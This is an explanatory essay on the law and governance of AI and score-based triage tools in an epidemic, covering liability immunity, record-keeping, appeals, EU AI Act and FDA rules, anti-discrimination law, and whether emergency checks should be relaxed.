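The best argument for immunity is that when two patients need the only dose, even a perfect decision leaves someone who could sue. Officers who fear a lawsuit may avoid choosing and treat whoever arrives first. Hospitals may delay activating a protocol for the same reason, which leaves doctors to ration alone, without a record. Jurors would also have weeks to examine a choice that an officer made in minutes.

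But immunity denies compensation to families whose relatives died through plain carelessness. It also gives hospitals less financial reason to test a rule before using it. The line HHS drew protects a conscious decision more readily than a failure to decide, so a hospital gains protection by adopting a formula, even if no one has tested it. Those who sought the January opinion also stood to benefit from it. McKnight's Senior Living reported that Argentum, an association of companies that run homes for older people, led the effort. That does not make the legal reasoning wrong, but patients had no comparable voice.

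The dispute depends partly on whether fear of lawsuits makes triage decisions more careful or more timid, and nobody in the dispute has established which. HHS's January opinion contains no evidence on this.

Officers have a much stronger case for immunity than institutions do. An officer cannot test the protocol in the middle of a night shift, while the hospital had months to do so. A state could therefore protect officers who follow a published protocol or record a good reason for departing from it. Protecting only those who follow it would encourage officers to accept scores they believe are wrong. The state could make the hospital's immunity depend on having tested the rule, kept records and heard appeals. A public fund could pay families without waiting for a court to find someone at fault, although it would still have to decide what to pay a patient like C.

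### What a record must hold

Nobody can explain a decision, or determine who should be liable for it, if the evidence behind it has not been kept. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, warns that errors are harder to investigate when a system is hard to interpret. A usable record lets someone who was not involved repeat the decision and rank the patients in the same order.

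| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Each value the system used, when staff measured it, and which values were missing or assumed | A score raised by sedation, or a blank location |
| The version of the rule or model, and its cut-offs | A patient ranked under last week's rule |
| The result, and what the officer could see | Whether the officer had any chance of noticing an error |
| The supply at that minute, and the priority of the other patients | Whether a correct score would have changed the outcome |
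| Who decided, when, and the reason for any override | Whether a person made a judgement or only signed |
| Who approved and tested the rule | Where responsibility lies if the rule itself was wrong |
| What happened to the patient, and to any appeal | Whether the error has happened before |

Software can save most of this automatically, so the officer may need to add only a line. Systems that change over time require more records. Greece's Eva updated its estimates every day, so an investigator would need the estimates from the day a traveller arrived. For a language model, the hospital should save the exact question, the full answer and the version of the model, because asking again may produce a different answer.

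A family should see the values recorded for their relative and how many patients had higher priority, but not other patients' names or records. The hospital can test its records by asking someone from another ward to reconstruct five old decisions a month, because if that person cannot do it, a court will not be able to either.

### Appeals that arrive in time

Under the new directive, an injured person will have three years to sue, according to Cuatrecasas' *New directive on liability for defective products*. But a patient who needs a ventilator may have just a few hours, so only an appeal inside the hospital can correct a wrong decision in time to help.

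Karen Hao, who covered the Stanford case for *MIT Technology Review*, told Marketplace that staff had no way to give feedback once the formula was in use. The residents got the list changed because more than a hundred of them could gather in front of journalists. A sedated patient cannot do that, and the patient's family may not be allowed into the building.

The hospital therefore has to start the process. It should tell the family and the treating doctor the patient's priority group, the values behind it, and a phone number that someone answers at night. The treating doctor should be able to appeal without waiting for the family, and a patient with no family needs someone to act for them. The person who hears the appeal should have had no part in the first decision and must have the power to change it.

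How quickly a complaint can be answered depends on what it is about. It takes minutes to check a claim that a blood result was wrong, a sedative was missed, or the officer skipped the lottery. An objection to the protocol itself, such as that it is unfair to dialysis patients, has to go to the committee that wrote it and will probably help only later patients. The hospital should tell the family this.

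Taking a ventilator away needs more caution than refusing one, because the patient may die before anyone can reverse a mistake. But keeping the machine in place during an appeal makes another patient wait. Suppose one planned removal in 20 rests on an error that an hour's check would catch, and each such error lowers survival by a net 50 percentage points. Checking every removal then raises survival by an average of 2.5 points. If the hour's delay lowers the waiting patient's chance of survival by two points, the check is worthwhile. If it lowers that chance by five, the hospital needs a faster check, or should check before the ventilator is due to move.

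## What the law requires and what it relaxes in an emergency

Suppose a company sells software, trained on past hospital records, that estimates how much intensive care would raise each emergency patient's chance of survival and ranks the patients for the free beds. It uses their age, laboratory results and hourly vital signs. A public hospital in Belgium and a private one in Ohio both want to use it in the next epidemic. The Belgian hospital will have to follow rules written for AI, most of which do not apply yet. The Ohio hospital will mostly face older laws on medical devices and discrimination.

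### Two routes to "high-risk" in the EU

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) reserves most of its duties for high-risk AI systems. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The imagined product meets this definition because it learned its weights. New York's colour chart probably does not, since the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Act would therefore not have covered most of the ranking systems that hospitals used for COVID-19.

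The product is high-risk for two reasons. First, Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and point 5(d) includes systems for emergency healthcare patient triage. Second, under Article 6(1), a device that contains AI is high-risk if it falls under a product law listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, and needs an outside assessment before sale.

A notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, would probably have to examine software like this. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) places a similar tool, which ranks intensive-care patients by their risk of getting worse, in device class IIa or IIb. The device rules put software in class III, the highest, if decisions based on it could cause death. Devices in all of these classes need a notified body's examination.

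The company might try to avoid this by selling the product as bed-management software. Freyer and colleagues note that purely administrative tools, including some that inform resource allocation, usually fall outside device law because they have no medical purpose. But Annex III would still cover the tool if the company intended it for triaging emergency patients and the Belgian hospital used it that way. The company could then carry out the AI Act's assessment itself, because Article 43 requires no notified body for this part of Annex III.

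### What the company and the hospital would owe

Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is "effective", or when an overseer has recognised the bias, as an unsolved problem. A warning on the screen might satisfy an inspector without helping the hospital catch any wrong rankings.

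Article 26 puts duties on the hospital, which the Act calls the deployer. The hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). A triage officer who may reverse a ranking but has 29 seconds to read the record arguably lacks that support, though the article sets no minimum time. The hospital must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell patients that an Annex III system helped make decisions about them.

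Article 27 requires public bodies, and private bodies providing public services, to assess how an Annex III system will affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The Belgian hospital would have to describe how and how often it will use the ranking, who could be harmed and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. A board should ask much the same questions anyway. A hospital may reuse parts of its data-protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office must supply a template.

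None of these articles specifies whether the hospital should save the most lives or the most years of life. National law may limit that choice, though Germany has had no federal triage statute since its Constitutional Court struck one down in 2025.

### What binds today

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

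| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Medical-device law and data-protection law | Now |
| Article 4, on supporting staff's understanding of AI | Since 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for a system listed in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27, which covers only Annex III systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for a device that is high-risk only through Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
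| High-risk systems meant for public authorities and already on the market | By 2 August 2030 |

So in December 2026 the Belgian hospital has no duty under the AI Act to appoint a trained overseer or assess how the AI affects patients' rights. It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but the amended Article 4 does not require it to guarantee a particular level.

Other laws fill part of the gap. The product needs certification as a medical device. Data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in SCHUFA (2023) that a score can itself be such a decision if others rely heavily on it.

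The amendment doesn't state which starting date applies to a product on both lists, such as the imagined one. On a literal reading, the earlier date, in 2027, applies because the product is in Annex III, regardless of the other list. The company could argue for August 2028 because the product follows the device law's assessment procedure. The hospital would be safer preparing for the 2027 date.

The company could also gain time by selling early. If it lawfully sells one copy of the system before the duties start, it can keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A public hospital would still have to comply by August 2030 if the system was meant for public authorities. This exemption saves hospitals from scrapping working equipment, but it also gives companies a reason to leave old designs alone. That is a bad incentive in an epidemic,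 because a model trained on last year's patients may need retraining within weeks, and a large enough change would trigger every postponed duty.

The duties could still be reduced for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the AI Act's matching requirements can then be limited. The Commission may limit the company's duties under Article 14 but not the hospital's under Articles 26 and 27, so the hospital's duties are less likely to be reduced this way.

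### Using a system before its assessment is complete

Article 46 of the AI Act allows a national authority, on a justified request, to authorise the use of a high-risk system before its assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The authorisation covers one country and lasts for a limited period, and the company must complete the assessment without undue delay. The authority must still conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight, because the exception postpones only the formal proof of compliance.

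If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, civil-protection authorities may start using a system without permission and request it during or after use. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding results is a meaningful penalty for a traffic model but a strange one for triage, because nobody can reverse a decision about a ventilator after the patient has died.

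The imagined product could not use Article 46, though, because it is a medical device and must rely on the exceptions in device law. Article 59 of the Medical Device Regulation allows a national authority to permit an uncertified device when its use is in the interest of public health or of patients' safety or health. The Commission can extend that permission across the EU in exceptional cases. Article 46 would mainly help systems outside device law, such as one that prioritizes emergency calls for ambulances.

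Under Article 27, a hospital using a system authorised through Article 46 must still do a rights assessment in an emergency, but it may be excused from sending the assessment to the authority.

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties but not the part of the Act that contains the Article 46 exception, so the exception formally applied from August 2026, 16 months before the first duties it could relax.

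### When the FDA treats decision support as a device

In Ohio the first issue is whether the product counts as a medical device. American law exempts decision-support software that meets all four criteria explained in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency issued this guidance on 6 January and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

| Criterion | The imagined product |
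|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors | Fails, because the FDA counts repeated hourly measurements as a pattern |
| It works with ordinary medical information, such as a single laboratory result | Fails for the same measurements |
| It supports a professional's judgement with recommendations and does not direct it | Doubtful, because a place in a queue is close to an instruction |
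| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Fails, because the decision is urgent |

The company could fix the first two failures by using one set of vital signs instead of an hourly series, but it could not easily fix the last. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. In effect, the agency treats a lack of time for human review as a sign that software needs a regulator's attention.

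The guidance's examples show how much depends on time. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant to help a doctor and patient plan. It will regulate a program that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. It will also regulate programs that raise an alarm for sepsis, warn of deterioration from hourly readings, or indicate whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The stroke program is the closest to the imagined product, since both indicate where an urgent patient should go.

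The FDA has not defined "time-critical". The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that the 2022 version left the same uncertainty, and that the agency moved the issue from the third criterion to the fourth without changing its overall approach. New York's ventilator protocol shows why a definition would help. Choosing between two patients who are both struggling to breathe is plainly time-critical, but a reassessment after 48 hours on a ventilator might leave an hour to read the record, and a company could argue that software for that step alone should be exempt. The guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else, so the argument would depend on the statute.

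Classifying the product as a device does not ban it. Freyer and colleagues expect such a tool to be in class II, the middle tier of the American system. Companies usually get a class II device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That takes months, which is a serious problem if the epidemic has already started.

### Emergency use authorisation

An emergency use authorisation lets a company supply an unapproved product, or an approved one for a new use, during a declared emergency. The government first determines that there is an emergency or a significant potential for one. The health secretary then declares that the circumstances justify authorising a type of product, such as medical devices. The FDA can authorise a particular product only after this declaration.

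To authorise a product for emergency use, the FDA must find that the disease can be serious or life-threatening, that it is reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. "May be effective" is a much lower standard than the reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness the agency usually requires for devices. The FDA can attach conditions, such as fact sheets for doctors and patients, record-keeping, and reports of harm. It can also revoke the authorisation if new evidence weighs against the product.

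In 2020 the FDA authorised CLEWICU in this way. The software, made by CLEW Medical, analyses intensive-care data to predict respiratory failure and unstable circulation, both common complications of COVID-19. The agency cleared a version through the ordinary process in early 2021. This sequence is a good model for others because a normal review followed the temporary permission while the pandemic was still going on.

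But CLEWICU only predicted which patients would get worse. The FDA could judge the imagined product's predictions in the same way, but not its criterion for who should get a bed. A hospital that told families "the FDA authorised this ranking" would be claiming approval for a value judgement that the agency had probably never examined.

### Discrimination law covers paper protocols too

The US health department's 2024 rule on "patient care decision support tools" is broader in one respect than either the AI Act or the FDA's guidance, because it covers non-automated tools, such as printed triage charts, as well as automated ones, such as neural networks. The department issued the rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-insurance law. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including almost all American hospitals.

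The rule forbids discrimination through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since 1 May 2025 it has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use those characteristics as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation concerning gender identity but left this section in force.

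The Ohio hospital would have to identify the hypothetical product because it uses age. Using age does not in itself make the product unlawful, and using it only to predict survival is easier to defend than deducting points from everyone over 70.

The duty to search for tools has a gap. SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of death, but a hospital that looked only for tools that use race as an input would miss it, because SOFA does not use race. The general ban might still apply, but someone would first have to compare death rates within each priority group, as Miller and colleagues did.

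#### The 2020 settlements

Disability-rights law changed several triage plans within weeks of the pandemic's start. The health department's Office for Civil Rights resolved complaints about state plans by agreement. In April 2020 Alabama withdrew an old plan that had allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Pennsylvania revised its guidelines later that month so that hospitals would assess patients individually and not mark them down for having a listed condition.

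Agreements with Tennessee in June and Utah in August dealt with how hospitals calculate the SOFA score. Its brain component depends partly on whether a patient can speak intelligibly. A man whose cerebral palsy has always affected his speech could gain points for a brain problem unrelated to his infection, and so be given lower priority for care. Under the revised plans, hospitals had to make reasonable adjustments for such patients. They also could not reassign a ventilator that a disabled person had brought from home.

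Utah's plan also stopped counting long-term life expectancy. If the imagined product ranked patients by added life-years, it would tend to rank people lower when their disabilities shorten their lives, which would invite the same kind of complaint. Ranking by added survival over the next few weeks would be safer, though the product's predictions could still be biased.

These settlements bind only the states that made them. The statutes behind them, including the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, apply in every state, and a health emergency does not suspend them. The settlements are the best evidence that legal checks can work quickly. Alabama's took about two weeks from complaint to agreement, and an official could read the offending sentence without running any software. A learned model that penalised the same patients through a combination of 40 inputs would have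 taken much longer to expose.

### Rules for federal agencies, and WHO's principles

A Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would have further duties because it is part of the federal government. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, replacing a 2024 Biden administration memo. The new memo applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. AI used for patients' diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is presumed to be high-impact.

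The memo gave agencies until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place. They must test a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train the operators, provide human oversight, and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that can't do this must stop using the system. The private hospital in Ohio has no such duties, even if it buys the same product.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice the memo requires for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to the budget office and review it every year. A year is far too long in an epidemic, so a hospital that relied on a waiver would need to set a much shorter limit itself.

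WHO's guidance *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) has the widest reach, but no country or company has to follow it. Its six principles are to protect human autonomy; to promote well-being, safety and the public interest; to ensure transparency and explainability; to foster responsibility and accountability; to ensure inclusiveness and equity; and to promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. A ministry in a country with no AI law can still make these principles binding on a seller by writing them into the purchasing contract.

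Principles of this kind must also be adapted for patients who cannot speak for themselves. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) reviews proposals for handling consent when a patient is unconscious. One is to rely on the existing legal exceptions for emergency care. Another is to require full consent for some tools and only notification for others, depending on how independently the tool acts, how far it departs from normal practice, how much it interacts with the patient, how risky it is, and how much administrative work consent would create. The imagined product's high risk would count in favour of full consent. But asking for consent makes little sense for a ranking, because a patient who refused would still need a place in the queue, and the hospital would need another way to assign one.

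### Should regulators relax the checks?

The US FDA's handling of COVID-19 tests in 2020 provided evidence both for and against relaxing review in an emergency. In February the agency required laboratories to get emergency authorisation for their own tests, while the test that CDC had sent out was faulty. Public-health laboratories lost weeks of testing while the virus spread undetected, and at the end of the month the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before it had reviewed their applications. In March it went further and allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many of these tests performed poorly, and in May the agency began requiring companies to apply for authorisation. The officials in charge later wrote that they should not have allowed sales without a review.

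These were laboratory tests, not ranking systems, but the two mistakes would look much the same with software. People who want faster access can point out that waiting is also a decision, and that its victims are harder to see because a patient who dies because a better ranking was stuck in review never appears in an incident report. Meanwhile, hospitals will keep triaging with whatever they have, which may be a score barely better than chance or a tired doctor's guess.

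Those who want to keep the checks can answer that a bad system does the most damage in an emergency. One authorisation can put the same fault into hundreds of hospitals in a week, and staff have less time than usual to notice it. New models also have a poor record, as the *BMJ* review of COVID-19 models showed. Temporary permissions carry a political danger too, because they are easy to extend and the officials who granted them may not want to hear that they were wrong.

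A calculation with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose the product has a 70% chance of being good and saving ten lives a week across a country, and a 30% chance of being bad and causing 20 deaths a week. The epidemic will last 24 weeks, and a four-week test would show whether the product is good or bad.

| Policy | First 4 weeks | Next 20 weeks | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
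| Use it at once and never check | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Test it for four weeks, then use it only if it is good | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Use it at once, and stop after four weeks if it is bad | 4 | 140 | 144 |

Without a check, the product saves one life a week on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). After a check it saves seven, because hospitals drop it if it is bad. Nearly all the benefit comes from checking at some point, and doing so before rather than during use makes a difference of only four lives.

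That small difference can easily reverse. Outcomes are harder to interpret once doctors act on a ranking, so a check during use may take longer than a silent test. If the check took five weeks, using the product at once would save an expected 138 lives, fewer than testing first would. If the product had only an even chance of being good, using it unchecked would cause five more deaths a week on average. But if the epidemic ended in four weeks, testing first would save nobody.

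The case for relaxing checks is therefore strongest when the wave is short, the product already has good evidence from a similar disease, and staff can stop it quickly. The case is weak for a new model that will be used for six months to allocate ventilators, and weaker still if nobody counts the results. Granting permission without requiring a count is the worst policy in the table.

### Safeguards that cost little time

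Most of the delay comes from a few steps, such as outside certification and large clinical trials. Several other safeguards take a day or less, and each is based on one of the rules above.

| Safeguard | Likely delay before use | Where the idea already appears in law |
|---|---|---|
| Name someone who can stop the system at any hour | Minutes | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Set a date when permission ends unless somebody renews it | Minutes | AI Act, Article 46 |
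| Switch on automatic logs, and save the model's version | Minutes, if the software has them | AI Act, Article 26 |
| Give staff one page on the inputs, the missing data and the known weaknesses | A few hours | The FDA's fourth criterion |
| Run last month's patients through it and count who ends up in each priority group, by age, sex, race and disability | About a day | The section 1557 rule |
| Compare predicted with actual deaths every week | None | Memorandum M-25-21 |

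The delays are rough estimates for a hospital with usable electronic records. A hospital with paper records might need a week for the count of past patients. It could do a smaller count by hand with 100 charts, which would miss subtle bias but catch an error as large as Stanford's.

A hospital should do the count before it uses the ranking, even if it rushes everything else, because the count is the only item in the table that can reveal an unfair rule before it harms anyone. The hospital still needs a silent test of the predictions before it uses the ranking to refuse anyone a bed.

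Regulators could build this into the permission itself. The authority could grant four weeks' use without requiring a finished assessment from the company, on condition that the hospitals send their weekly counts. It would renew the permission only if the counts arrived and looked acceptable, and the company would continue the full assessment in the meantime. If the hospitals were too busy to send the counts, the permission would lapse and they would return to their previous protocol.
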